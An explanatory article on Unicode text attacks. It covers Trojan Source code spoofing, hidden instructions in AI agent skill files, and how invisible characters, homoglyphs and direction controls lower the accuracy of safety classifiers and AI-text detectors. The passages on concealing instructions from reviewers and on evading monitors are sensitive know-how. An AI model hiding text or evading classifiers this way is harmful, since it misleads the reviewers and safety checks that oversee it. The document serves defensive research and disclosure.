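Direction controls change the levels that determine the order in which text is displayed. An embedding starts a nested stretch of text with its own direction, and an override forces every character in the stretch to run one way. An isolate also starts a nested stretch, but the text inside and the text outside cannot affect each other's order. Unicode added isolates in version 6.3 because embeddings affected the order of the surrounding text too much. Each kind of control has a closing character. If the writer leaves it out, the effect lasts until the end of the paragraph, which in code is normally the end of the line.

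A compiler doesn't need direction controls because it reads characters in their stored order. As long as the screen shows the same order, the reviewer and the compiler read the same program.

### The Trojan Source attack

In *Trojan Source*, released in 2021 and published in final form in 2023, Boucher and Anderson showed how the order in which code is displayed can differ from the order in which the compiler reads it. Most programming languages reject stray control characters in the code itself but allow them in comments, which the compiler ignores, and in strings, which are text that a program handles as data. A direction control inside a comment can still change how the rest of the line looks. Boucher and Anderson found that the rearranged line could also look like valid code, so the reviewer would see a normal program different from the one the compiler received.

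They describe three effects:

- **Early return.** A function stops sooner than it appears to, because an instruction that looks like part of a comment is really code. In their Python demonstration, an account that should have dropped from 100 to 50 stayed at 100.
- **Commenting-out.** A line that looks like code is really part of a comment, so it never runs. In a C program, the reviewer sees a check that the user is an administrator, but the compiler finds no such check.
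- **Stretched string.** Text that appears to come after a string is really inside it, so a comparison between two strings that look equal fails.

Anderson's announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hiding Vulnerabilities in Source Code*, listed eight affected languages: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The final paper adds SQL, Bash, assembly language and Solidity, a language for Ethereum contracts. Of the twelve, only Solidity had a compiler with an existing defence. The compiler rejected embeddings and overrides but accepted isolates, so the attack still worked. A filter with an incomplete list of characters can be bypassed the same way.

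The attack also depends on the program that displays the code. In October 2021, Boucher and Anderson tested common editors and three websites where developers store and review code. The three sites, GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab, showed the misleading version in every browser tested except Safari, which put the characters in the wrong order. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code showed it on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. The editor Vim, by default, displayed the controls as code point numbers instead of applying them.

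A related attack uses look-alike letters instead of direction controls. The website that accompanies the *Trojan Source* paper shows two functions whose names both look like "sayHello", although one contains a Cyrillic Н. A reviewer may think the program calls one when it calls the other. Boucher and Anderson got this attack to work in ten of the twelve languages. The Rust compiler built the program but warned about the mixed scripts, and the GNU compilers for C and C++ rejected it.

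Invisible characters in function names worked much less well, because nearly all the compilers tested reported an error. Compiler developers had evidently thought about some forms of hidden text before 2021, but not about direction controls in comments and strings.

### Disclosure to 19 organizations

On July 25, 2021, Boucher and Anderson began notifying 19 companies and other organizations that maintained compilers, editors or code hosts, and gave them 99 days to prepare fixes before publication. All 19 confirmed receiving the report, and nine eventually committed to releasing a patch. Eleven had programs that pay for reports of security flaws, and five of those paid an average of about $2,246.

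Some recipients closed the report almost at once because it didn't resemble any flaw they knew. Boucher and Anderson found that naming the products at risk was the most effective way to get a response. They also got help from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws. Two recipients experimented with the technique in public before the 99 days were over.

The attacks have two entries in the CVE list, the public register of security flaws. CVE-2021-42574 covers text reordering, and CVE-2021-42694 covers look-alike names. The supplier of the affected product normally issues the CVE number, but the researchers had to get these two from MITRE, the issuer of last resort, which recorded both flaws against the Unicode specification.

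By the time of the final paper, several tools had changed:

| Tool | Type | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Code host | Shows a warning banner and makes direction controls visible |
| Bitbucket | Code host | Makes direction controls visible |
| GitLab | Code host | Marks direction controls and possible look-alikes |
| Visual Studio Code | Editor | Marks direction controls and possible look-alikes by default |
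| Emacs | Editor | Highlights suspicious uses of direction controls |
| Rust | Compiler | Reports an error for direction controls placed directly in the code |
| GCC | Compiler | Gives a warning by default |
| LLVM | Compiler project | Added checks to a separate tool, clang-tidy, but no compiler warning, to avoid slowing compilation |
| Java | Language | Made no change and called it an issue for code editors |

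Developers can still put direction controls in the text that a Rust program displays by writing each one as an escape sequence, a short code in ordinary characters that reviewers can see.

### Evidence of earlier use

To find out whether anyone had already used the attack, Boucher and Anderson gave GitHub a search pattern for direction controls left open at the end of a comment or string. GitHub ran it on more than a billion commits (recorded changes to code) from January to mid-October 2021. The pattern matched 7,444 commits, which led to 2,096 files that were still public.

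Of these results, 98.8% were false positives. Some came from badly formed but harmless strings in right-to-left languages. Others had a direction control at the start of a file path, and Boucher and Anderson suspected that most came from developer tools that inserted the characters incorrectly. The remaining 1.2% used techniques similar to Trojan Source, though not always maliciously. One file, from a security tool that checks for such characters, included an example of the problem. Some JavaScript files used direction controls to make code harder to read, which developers may do to protect it from copying. Members of the Rust project searched every package ever submitted to the language's public collection and found no sign of an attack.

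The 98.8% figure makes the check sound worse than it is, because it is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless commits that were flagged. The latter, the false-positive rate, was below eight in a million. A code host could therefore show a warning for unclosed controls without bothering many developers. Nearly all of the warnings would be about harmless text, though, so developers might learn to ignore them.

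### The argument over compilers

Russ Cox, who then led development of the Go language at Google, objected on the day the attack became public. In *On "Trojan Source" Attacks*, Cox (2021) wrote that "none of this is true" in response to Boucher and Anderson's claims that the attack was new, posed an immediate threat, was invisible to reviewers, and should be blocked by compilers.

He pointed to earlier examples in Go, Rust, C++ and Ruby, the oldest from 2017. Engelhardt (2021), replying to the announcement on a security mailing list, also called the idea "Not so novel" and mentioned a picture from 2018 or earlier. Boucher and Anderson themselves cite older malware that used direction controls to disguise a file's type. After publication, they also found an earlier Go issue that reported something close to a stretched string but had not led to a patch. People had clearly known the basic idea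 for years before 2021 without fixing the problem, so a coordinated disclosure was still useful.

Cox also denied that the change was invisible. He argued that people only see code through software, which can show them whatever its developers choose. He added that any editor that colours comments differently from code would reveal the published examples. In Boucher and Anderson's tests, however, only some attacks produced odd colours, and only in some editors. The two researchers expected most developers not to notice the colours, let alone investigate. Neither side measured how often reviewers spot the problem.

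Cox noted that the attack requires a project to accept changes from people it doesn't trust. Such people could probably find subtler ways to hide malicious code, and many projects don't read incoming code closely anyway. In his example, an attacker took over the JavaScript package event-stream and put malicious code only in a compressed version of the file, which people rarely read. The developers of an affected program missed it. Cox's objection is less convincing for code copied from websites. Boucher and Anderson point out that direction controls usually survive copying and pasting, so a developer can bring them into a project without accepting a change from anyone.

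The main disagreement was over whether to fix compilers. Cox argued that fixing them would leave many other programs exposed, because build tools and configuration readers also accept files with comments and strings. Rust had released a compiler fix that day, but as far as he could tell, its package manager would still accept direction controls in a project's configuration file. He thought fixing review tools made more sense, since most projects use one review website and a few editors.

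Boucher and Anderson accepted that the flaw belongs, strictly speaking, to the language and not the compiler. They still wanted compiler checks because these protect much of the software world at once, including developers whose editors don't show the characters. They saw a warning about direction controls as similar to the one C compilers already give about gets, a notoriously unsafe function. They preferred to reject only controls that a comment or string leaves open, rather than ban them all, so that people who write comments in Hebrew or Arabic could keep using them.

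The two sides partly agreed. Boucher and Anderson also asked editors and code hosts to show the characters, and Cox welcomed GitHub's new warning. Visible markers help with any kind of file, but only if someone looks at it in a program that displays them. A compiler check doesn't need a reader, but it covers only the files that the compiler processes. Cox worried that such a check would give people a false sense of security, but that is a weak reason to omit the check if its limits are described accurately.

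### Unicode's guidance on source code

The Unicode Consortium set up a working group on the problem in early 2022, as Davis (2023) recounts in *Source Code Handling*. The group's main result is Unicode Technical Standard #55, *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Unicode Consortium, 2024, version 2).

The Consortium rejects a ban on direction controls because code can display in a misleading order without them. In one of its examples, a loop written in Ada appears to go through the Hebrew alphabet from the first letter to the last, but the two letters are stored in the opposite order, so the range is empty and the loop never runs. The line contains no direction controls. Hebrew letters normally display from right to left, which is enough to reverse the range on the screen, so neither a ban nor a search for unclosed controls would catch the problem.

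The same behaviour causes trouble for honest programmers. If someone translates an error message and a variable name in a line of C# into Hebrew, a plain text display splits the message and puts the parts of the command in the wrong order. The program still works, but people can barely read the code.

The Consortium's main solution is to display code according to its structure. An editor divides each line into atoms, the standard's term for pieces whose order matters to the language. A name is one atom, and so is the content of a one-line comment. The editor shows the atoms in a fixed order, usually left to right, and applies the Bidirectional Algorithm only inside each one. A Hebrew word then reads correctly, but neither the word nor a direction control in a comment can change where neighboring code appears.

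According to a 2022 Unicode Consortium working paper, Microsoft's Visual Studio already did this. Visual Studio Code has done it since version 1.66, though it treats comments slightly differently. Both therefore correct the display, which a warning banner doesn't do.

Code also appears in emails, terminal windows and other places that display it as plain text, without regard to its structure. For these, the Consortium describes a tool that adds or removes direction marks so that the code looks right. The tool also closes any control left open inside a comment, without changing what the program does. To guard against spoofing, a project could require all its code to go through this tool. The tool works only if the language allows direction marks between the parts of a line, as Ada and Rust do. The Consortium also suggests a warning when the effect of a direction control extends beyond its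 atom, which is close to the check that Boucher and Anderson wanted.

The guidance also covers line breaks. Unicode has several characters that can end a line, and editors and compilers don't all recognize the same ones. In one of the Consortium's examples, an editor shows a comment with a safety check on the line below, but the compiler treats both as a single comment and skips the check. Syntax colouring doesn't reveal the mismatch, because it follows the editor's line breaks rather than the compiler's. The remedy is for languages and editors to recognize the same set of line breaks.

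For look-alike names, the Consortium recommends comparing the skeletons of the names in a program. Unlike ordinary prose, a program contains its own list of names to compare. A simple editor can compare the names within one file, and a more capable one can compare those across a project. A compiler can be more precise because it knows which names are in scope at each point and can ignore pairs that are never in scope together. Rust's compiler warns about any two confusable names in the same library.

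The Consortium advises against highlighting every letter that looks like a basic Latin one. In a program with Russian names, such a check would mark letters everywhere, and the programmer would turn it off. Russian programmers are among those most likely to need a good check, because they switch keyboard layouts while typing and can easily leave a Latin letter in a Russian word.

Canonicalization needs particular care in code. The Consortium recommends that languages treat canonically equivalent names as the same name, but it warns that a language that adopts this rule late can change existing programs. Its example has two counters, one for the lines in each document and one for the total. Both have the same French name, but one is spelled with a ready-made é and the other with an e and a separate accent. The program works without normalization, but if the language normalizes names, the two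 become one inside the loop, and the program reports twice the correct number for each document and a total of zero. The Consortium also says that languages should not silently normalize the contents of strings.

### The skeleton for bidirectional text

The internal skeleton can miss names that match only after software reorders them for display. In Davis's example, one variable name is stored as the letter A, the Hebrew letter alef and the digit 1, and another as A, 1 and alef. In left-to-right text, both appear as A, 1, alef.

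The Unicode Consortium covers such cases in UTS #39 with a function called bidiSkeleton. The program gives it a string and a direction, which can be left to right, right to left or the direction of the first strong character. The function then does the following:

1. It puts the characters in the order in which they would appear on the screen.
2. It moves any accents or similar marks back behind the letters they belong to.
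3. It replaces each symbol that would appear mirrored with its mirror image.
4. It computes the internal skeleton of the result, as described earlier for "paypal".

The standard's example uses two strings that each contain the Hebrew letter shin with a dot. The dots are different characters, and the first string starts with a Latin A while the second starts with a Greek alpha. The table shows what happens to the strings in left-to-right text.

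| Stage | First string | Second string |
|---|---|---|
| As stored | Latin A, 1, <, shin with dot | Greek alpha, shin with dot, >, 1 |
| In display order | Latin A, 1, <, shin with dot | Greek alpha, 1, >, shin with dot |
| After mirroring | Latin A, 1, <, shin with dot | Greek alpha, 1, <, shin with dot |
| Skeleton | Latin A, l, <, shin, dot above | Latin A, l, <, shin, dot above |

The skeletons match, so the strings are confusable in left-to-right text. In a right-to-left paragraph, they look different because the A and the 1 stay next to each other in the first string but end up at opposite ends of the second. Whether two strings are confusable can therefore depend on the direction of the surrounding paragraph as well as on their own characters.

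The extra steps take more computing time, but a program can skip them for left-to-right text that contains no right-to-left letters. According to Davis, the Consortium planned to add bidiSkeleton to ICU, its widely used software library, in October 2023. The Unicode Consortium noted in 2024 that Rust's compiler compared names without reordering them and so would miss a pair like the one with alef.

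### Agent skills and instruction files

Developers of AI agents now also have to review the instruction files stored with a project. Agents that write code often read these files, which can affect which tools an agent uses and which files it trusts. Google Cloud treats them as a separate part of the attack surface, alongside files that run commands directly. Many agents can also load skills, packages of instructions and code that give them new abilities.

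Hidden text is more serious in a language model's instruction files than in a program's comments, because the model reads the whole file and text that the reviewer can't see may affect it directly. A compiler ignores comments, so Trojan Source had to change what the surrounding code appeared to do.

Skills come from public marketplaces, much as other software does. Users of the agent OpenClaw find them on a site called ClawHub, as described in February by VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware. The agent reads a skill's documentation when needed and follows the instructions. Skills are also third-party code with real access to the user's system, and many have set-up steps that involve the user running commands or downloading programs.

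Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* (2026) shows that invisible tag characters hidden in a real skill can get past human review and reach certain models. It comes with a basic scanner to find them.

It is harder to say how common this is. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues analysed 3,984 skills from major marketplaces in early 2026. They confirmed 76 malicious payloads and found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills. Several of the malicious skills were still available when the paper was published. These figures cover security problems of every kind. Even if all 76 payloads used hidden characters and each was in a different skill, they would affect less than 2% of the skills analysed.

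VirusTotal later analysed a much larger collection of 35,878 skills. In October 2026 it published *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers*, which treats concealment as something real malicious skills do, rather than only as a demonstration. The figure of 35,878 covers every skill in the collection, so it does not show how common hidden text or invisible characters are.

Instructions can also be hard to spot when they contain no invisible characters. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) puts hidden instructions in its highest risk category and lists three forms: Unicode tricks, base64 (data written as ordinary letters and digits) and text in another language. Stripping invisible characters would address only some of the Unicode tricks.

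### What AI code reviewers read

An AI code reviewer that receives a file as text gets the code points in their stored order, as a compiler does, so the reordering in Trojan Source should not mislead it the way it misleads a person. If a security check is really inside a comment, it is also there in the AI reviewer's copy. The model may still not notice that the check is missing. An AI reviewer that worked from a picture of the code would have the same problem as a person.

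Look-alike names are a less clear case. The two versions of "sayHello" reach the model as different strings, but the model still has to recognize that the difference matters. An ordinary program can reliably detect look-alike names by comparing skeletons, as Rust's compiler does.

Scanners for agent skills combine fixed rules with language models. The one described in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* uses several models as judges. A rule can find every tag character in a file, and a model can judge whether the instructions fit the skill's stated purpose. VirusTotal has also extended Code Insight, its AI-based code analysis, to OpenClaw skills.

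A count of the malicious skills a scanner finds doesn't give its detection rate, because the count leaves out the skills it missed. To measure how well AI reviewers handle hidden characters, researchers would need to test them on files known to contain such characters and on the same files with the characters removed. They would also need to record what the software does to a file before the model reads it. If the software deletes the direction controls first, the AI reviewer still gets the code in the order the compiler reads it, but loses the evidence that someone made the code look different to a person.

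## How tokenizers and classifiers react to altered characters

Classifiers built on language models take tokens as input, not characters. The tokenizer may delete an invisible character, keep it, or split the word around it, so two classifiers with different tokenizers can get quite different input from the same email.

### From text to numbers

A tokenizer usually goes through four steps:

1. It may clean or normalize the text. Hugging Face's *Components*, part of the documentation for a widely used tokenizer library, describes this step as optional.
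2. It splits the text into pieces that appear in its vocabulary, a fixed list of known strings. Many tokenizers first divide the text at spaces and punctuation.
3. If the vocabulary has no piece for a character, the tokenizer falls back on the character's bytes or puts an "unknown" token in its place.
4. It replaces each piece with its number in the vocabulary. The model uses this number to look up a vector, a list of values that represents the token and that the model learned in training.

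Developers usually create a tokenizer's vocabulary by running an algorithm over a large collection of text. Frequent strings get their own token, and rarer ones stay in pieces (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025, *TokSuite*). The word "dogs" may be one token or two, "dog" and "s". Even the typo "teh" can become a token if it is common enough. An ordinary English word is therefore likely to have its own token, but the same word with a Cyrillic letter in it is probably too rare to get one.

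Of the two fallbacks in the third step, only the byte fallback preserves which character was in the text, because sequences of the 256 possible bytes can represent any character in Unicode. The unknown token is the same for every unfamiliar character, so the model can't distinguish between them.

### Three approaches to cleaning

The main tokenizer designs differ most in the first step. Some begin by removing control characters. One is the tokenizer for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many classifiers still build on. According to Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, it deletes control characters and turns every kind of space into an ordinary one by default. The term "control characters" is broad here, because Altıntaş and colleagues list zero-width characters among those that multilingual BERT removes or replaces, although Unicode classes the zero-width space as "Format"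 rather than "Control".

Other tokenizers apply NFKC, a Unicode normalization form that also removes differences of style. In Hugging Face's example, the single character ﬁ in "ﬁne" becomes an ordinary f and i. SentencePiece, a tool for building tokenizers, uses NFKC by default, with some extra handling of spaces. But NFKC, like NFC, leaves a Cyrillic а unchanged.

SentencePiece also has an "identity" setting that does no normalization, and it saves the chosen rule in the model file. A developer therefore can't tell from the tool's name whether or how the text is normalized. Gemma-2 and Phi-3, for example, split text in the SentencePiece style but don't normalize it.

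A third group works on bytes and keeps everything. ByT5, for example, has a vocabulary of only 259 entries and does not clean its input, so a zero-width space reaches the model as three bytes. Many recent language models combine a large learned vocabulary with a fallback to bytes.

The table shows six of the 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared.

| Tokenizer | Unicode normalization | Zero-width characters | Characters not in the vocabulary |
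|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | None | Removed or replaced | Unknown token |
| XGLM | NFKC | Removed or replaced | Bytes |
| Qwen-3 | NFC | Kept | Bytes |
| GPT-4o | None | Kept | Bytes |
| TokenMonster | NFD | Kept | Ignored |
| ByT5 | None | Kept as three bytes | Bytes |

(The last entry for XGLM may not hold in every case, since the same paper describes XGLM producing an unknown token for a flag emoji.)

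Of the 14 tokenizers, ten apply no Unicode normalization and 12 keep zero-width characters. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that ten tokenizers registered the hidden characters in their study. Keeping these characters may be useful, because a classifier must receive them to learn to treat them as suspicious.

### One word, three results

In the phishing emails of 2026, the word "funding" had an invisible tag space (U+E0020) between the n and the d. Microsoft describes three things that a tokenizer might do with it:

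- It may remove the tag space during cleaning. The classifier then receives "funding", exactly as it would from an ordinary email.
- It may keep the tag space and split the word into "fun", the tag character and "ding".
- It may produce rare or unknown tokens.

A byte-level tokenizer would pass on 11 bytes, seven for the letters and four for the tag space. All the letters are still in the right order, but they are no longer all next to each other.

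Microsoft presents these results as possibilities and doesn't say which email classifiers produce each one. A tokenizer that only applies a Unicode normalization form would not give the first result, because these forms leave the tag space in place. A tokenizer that replaces invisible characters with ordinary spaces would not give it either, because "fun ding" is still two pieces.

### Why a score can rise or fall

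An altered character can change a classifier's score in two ways. First, it can remove a familiar token. Suppose a spam filter has learned to treat "funding" as a sign of spam. If an altered character splits the word into "fun" and "ding", the filter loses this evidence unless it has also learned what the two pieces mean together.

The second is that unfamiliar tokens appear. If the training data contained hardly any tag characters, the model has had little chance to learn a useful vector for them or how to score texts that contain them. The score for such a text is then partly arbitrary. This can happen even if every word is intact, for instance when an invisible character sits between two words.

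Either effect can raise or lower a classifier's score. Losing the token for "funding" would lower a spam score, but losing a word that the filter associates with harmless mail would raise it. The effect of a rare token depends on where it appeared in training. Tag characters might raise the spam score if they appeared mostly in spam, but might not if they appeared mostly in the flag of Wales emoji. An altered text can therefore cause a false alarm as well as a missed detection.

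### The "Bad Characters" study

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) made the first broad measurement of these effects, covering four classes of change. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which appeared two months earlier, covered only zero-width characters and identified 24 that could affect a classifier. Boucher's thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024), explains more fully how each of the four classes affects the model's input.

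| Class | Change to the text | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Extra characters that software draws as nothing | Unknown tokens, sometimes with the surrounding word in shorter pieces |
| Homoglyphs | Look-alikes in place of ordinary letters | A rarer token than usual, or an unknown one |
| Reorderings | Direction controls that make the displayed order differ from the stored order | The controls, and the other characters in their stored order |
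| Deletions | Extra characters, each followed by a control such as backspace that removes it from the display | The controls and the extra characters |

The fourth class, deletions, is the least practical. According to the study's website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, deletions stay hidden only in some settings, such as text printed by a Python program. Boucher found that they left visible traces in most web browsers, and most systems leave out the deleted characters when someone copies the text.

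The researchers tested eight systems on five tasks: translation, detecting toxic content, finding names in a text, recognizing emotions, and textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five were open models published by Facebook, by IBM or on Hugging Face. The other three were commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Google's Perspective API, which websites use to detect toxic comments.

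Boucher and colleagues made up to five changes to each text. They found that a single change could significantly reduce the performance of a vulnerable model and that three were enough to make most of the models useless. Because they kept the most damaging changes they found for each text, these results show the effect of a deliberate attack, not of a soft hyphen accidentally copied from a web page.

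To test the detection of toxic content, the researchers used 250 sentences from Wikipedia discussions, all already labeled "toxic". Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's classifier by up to 75%, while invisible characters had no effect. In a test with 50 sentences, Google's Perspective API was also vulnerable to at least three of these four types of alteration. Because all the sentences were toxic, these tests could measure only missed detections, not how often altered but harmless comments would trigger a false alarm.

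Invisible characters didn't affect IBM's classifier. Boucher suggests that the training data may have contained such characters or, more likely, that the tokenizer ignored them. Invisible characters also had no effect on the models for names and emotions, which were BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A plausible reason is the cleaning step in BERT's tokenizer.

The entailment model, RoBERTa, was vulnerable to all four classes, including invisible characters. RoBERTa has almost the same architecture as BERT but a different tokenizer. The models were doing different tasks, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the tokenizer caused the difference.

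Other tests confirm that the errors can go in more than one direction. The researchers tried to push each text towards every possible label. With five changes, they succeeded in up to 80% of cases for entailment, though about 33% would have counted as successes without any changes because one of the three labels was already correct. Success rates reached about 90% for names and 79% for emotions.

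### The defences proposed in 2021

Boucher and colleagues doubted that a better tokenizer would be a sufficient defence. Adding an invisible character to the vocabulary gives it its own token, but that token would still be rare in the training data. It would also not help against reorderings, which leave ordinary letters in an unusual order.

The most general defense that "Bad Characters" proposes is to turn the text into a picture and read it back with OCR, as Microsoft's email filter can do. The paper tests this with Facebook's translation model, on 500 altered sentences for each class of attack. OCR stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It needed no retraining, but it sometimes misread unaltered text, which lowered the model's normal translation score by 6.2%. The paper does not report a similar test for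 the toxic-content classifiers, where the loss of accuracy might be different.

For systems that can't afford OCR, Boucher suggests a separate remedy for each class:

- **Invisible characters:** delete a standard set of them before the text reaches the tokenizer.
- **Homoglyphs:** replace rare look-alikes with their common counterparts.
- **Reorderings:** apply the Bidirectional Algorithm, so that the stored order matches the displayed one.
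- **Deletions:** carry out the deletion before the model reads the text, or show a warning.

Homoglyphs are the hardest to deal with because Unicode is so large that a complete table of replacements would be difficult to write. Boucher therefore also suggests checking for mixed scripts within each word. People often use two languages in one sentence but seldom mix two alphabets in one word, so this check suits ordinary prose better than one that flags any text with more than one script. A system could flag a mixed-script word or convert the odd letters to the word's main script. The check would still miss look-alikes within one script, such as a capital I in place of a lowercase l.

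According to the study's website, the right defence for an English-language system may be wrong for a multilingual search engine. The same caution applies to AI monitors, since many must process text in several languages.

### Tests since 2021

Later studies show that the problem persists, though few test both the damage and a repair. One exception is Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, who built a Polish safety classifier for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. During training, their software altered some examples with typing errors, changed accents, digits in place of letters, and homoglyphs.

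They then added a cleaning step that tries to undo such alterations before the classifier reads a text. Without any retraining, this raised the classifier's average score on altered text by 6.9 percentage points across the five categories. It also cut by two-thirds the number of cases in which an alteration changed the classifier's answer. The result suggests that cleaning is still worthwhile when a model has already trained on altered examples.

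Górski and colleagues also used a separate set of harmful prompts to test the effect of training three language models on altered examples. The training improved the scores of two models and lowered the score of the third.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) checked whether altered text messages would arrive intact before testing spam detectors on them. Invisible characters and homoglyphs survived in both SMS and its successor, RCS, and the messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. Direction controls did not survive, because the messaging app corrupted them while the sender was composing the message. An alteration that works well in a laboratory may therefore never reach a detector for text messages.

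Boucher also tested two chatbots that search the web, Google's Bard and Bing's GPT-4 chatbot, by comparing the sources they cited for plain and altered versions of the same questions. With homoglyphs, the mismatch between the two lists of sources rose by 93 percentage points for Bing and 100 for Bard. With zero-width characters, it rose by 18 to 37 points. Both chatbots are now old. The test also can't separate the language model from the search engine behind it, so a different list of sources doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the question.

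Classifiers that detect AI-written text have received more attention. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), for example, homoglyphs reduced the detection rate of a RoBERTa classifier from 100% to 59%.

### What makes a model vulnerable

Most of these studies make it hard to tell whether the tokenizer, the training data or the model itself caused an error, because all three differ between systems. Altıntaş and colleagues partly solved this problem by training 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors, and started from the same initial values. The training text was in English, Chinese, Persian, Italian and Turkish.

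The researchers asked each model simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, in ordinary and altered versions. They measured the relative drop in accuracy:

(accuracy on ordinary questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on ordinary questions

A result of 0.11 means the model lost 11% of its original accuracy, and a negative result means it did better on the altered questions. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

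| Tokenizer | Homoglyphs in English | Zero-width characters in Persian | Zero-width characters in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| XGLM | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Phi-3 | 0.03 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| ByT5 | 0.06 | 0.32 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Aya | 0.28 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

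Cleaning explains some of these results. The BERT tokenizer had the smallest drop in Persian and none in Chinese, as expected if it removes zero-width characters. NFKC helped XGLM considerably with letters in decorative Unicode styles, where it lost 0.11 compared with 0.53 for the average model. XGLM can't reproduce these styles as a result, but this matters less for a classifier, which only has to give a score.

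But no design was best at everything. ByT5 handled homoglyphs well but was worse than average with zero-width characters in Persian. Phi-3 did as well as XGLM on homoglyphs without any normalization. The language mattered too, probably because Persian uses some zero-width characters in ordinary spelling, so a misplaced one can disturb the spacing and the way letters join.

The test used question-answering language models, not safety classifiers, and its alterations imitated everyday accidents rather than a determined attack. It had only about 28 English examples on average for each kind of change, so a difference of a few hundredths may reflect a single answer. The tokenizers also differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute a result to any one feature.

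Training data can matter as much as the tokenizer. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that uses a cleaning program to replace homoglyphs and remove invisible characters. An earlier version cleaned both the training texts and the texts it had to classify. This was a mistake because it removed the altered examples from which the detector could learn. The final version trains on raw text and cleans only the texts it has to classify, which the paper found to be an effective defence.

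Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem. Altıntaş and colleagues trained the same model in three sizes, with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters. The largest was better at ordinary questions, but the average drop in accuracy across all kinds of alteration hardly changed, at 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. Much larger commercial-scale models with far more training were only modestly more robust.

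The researchers conclude that the tokenizer's design matters more than the model's size. That conclusion is less certain for look-alike letters, because the averages also cover changes such as grammatical errors and mathematical notation, and the researchers note that size did make a difference for "noise", a category that includes homoglyphs in their main results. A developer who replaces a small classifier with a larger one may see some improvement, but can only find out by testing it on altered text, with the same cleaning step and tokenizer it will use in practice.

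## Measured damage and repair in detectors of AI-written text

Universities, employers and websites use output classifiers called detectors to estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Researchers have published large collections of human and machine text for testing these detectors. Some collections include versions of the texts with look-alike letters or invisible characters, so we can measure how much these characters reduce a detector's accuracy and how much of that accuracy cleaning the text restores.

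Most tests alter only the machine-written texts, to find out whether someone could disguise them. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026), Shill and Nandi also made the same changes to human texts. They found that a detector could appear to improve while flagging almost every altered human text as machine-written.

### The texts, the detectors and the threshold

Most of the evidence comes from a collection introduced in *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which covers eleven language models and eight kinds of writing, including news, recipes, poetry and Reddit posts. Each text also comes in eleven altered versions. One replaces letters with look-alikes, mostly Cyrillic, wherever a suitable one exists, and another inserts zero-width spaces throughout. Others include versions with misspellings, extra spaces or synonyms, and a paraphrase by another model.

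Shill and Nandi took 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of two collections, RAID and DetectRL. They used DetectRL's original texts because they found that a third of the "human" texts in two of its ready-made sets were machine-written.

The tests covered nine detectors. Seven rely on the probabilities that an existing language model gives to the tokens in a text. The simplest averages the logarithms of these probabilities (the log-likelihood) and treats predictable text as more likely to come from a machine. Another uses each token's rank among the model's predictions. The other five are Binoculars, which compares two related models, a method called Lastde, and three versions of Fast-DetectGPT. The remaining two, RADAR and a RoBERTa classifier, were trained on examples of human and machine text.

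Each detector gives a text a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Shill and Nandi used half of the unaltered human texts to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. On the other half, the detectors flagged an average of 1.1% of the texts from RAID and 0.9% of those from DetectRL, close to the 1% target.

Binoculars flagged 6 of the 720 remaining human texts from RAID and 531 of the 720 machine texts (74%). With zero-width spaces added and the threshold unchanged, it flagged 886 of the 1,440 human texts (62%).

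### One-sided and two-sided scoring

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Near 0, the detector almost always gives the human text the higher score.

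Let S be a detector's score, H the unaltered human texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ the human and machine texts after alteration a. Shill and Nandi compare two versions of AUROC:

One-sided: AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

Two-sided: AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

One-sided scoring compares altered machine texts with unaltered human ones, so a detector can appear accurate just by reacting to the alteration. If zero-width spaces give any text that contains them a very high score, the one-sided AUROC will be close to 1, even if the detector can no longer distinguish human writing from machine writing. Two-sided scoring alters both groups, so the alteration can't reveal which texts came from a machine.

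Human texts can also pick up these characters through formatting or copying, and a detector that reacts to them by accident may treat them as a sign of either human or machine authorship. One-sided scoring would be reasonable if, in practice, only machine texts contained them.

The results depend heavily on whether the AUROC is one-sided or two-sided. Across RAID's 99 combinations of detector and alteration, the one-sided AUROC rose significantly in 18, while the two-sided AUROC rose significantly in none and fell significantly in 39. Across DetectRL's 63 combinations, the one-sided AUROC rose significantly in 13, while the two-sided AUROC rose in none and fell in 54.

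### A worked case: log-likelihood

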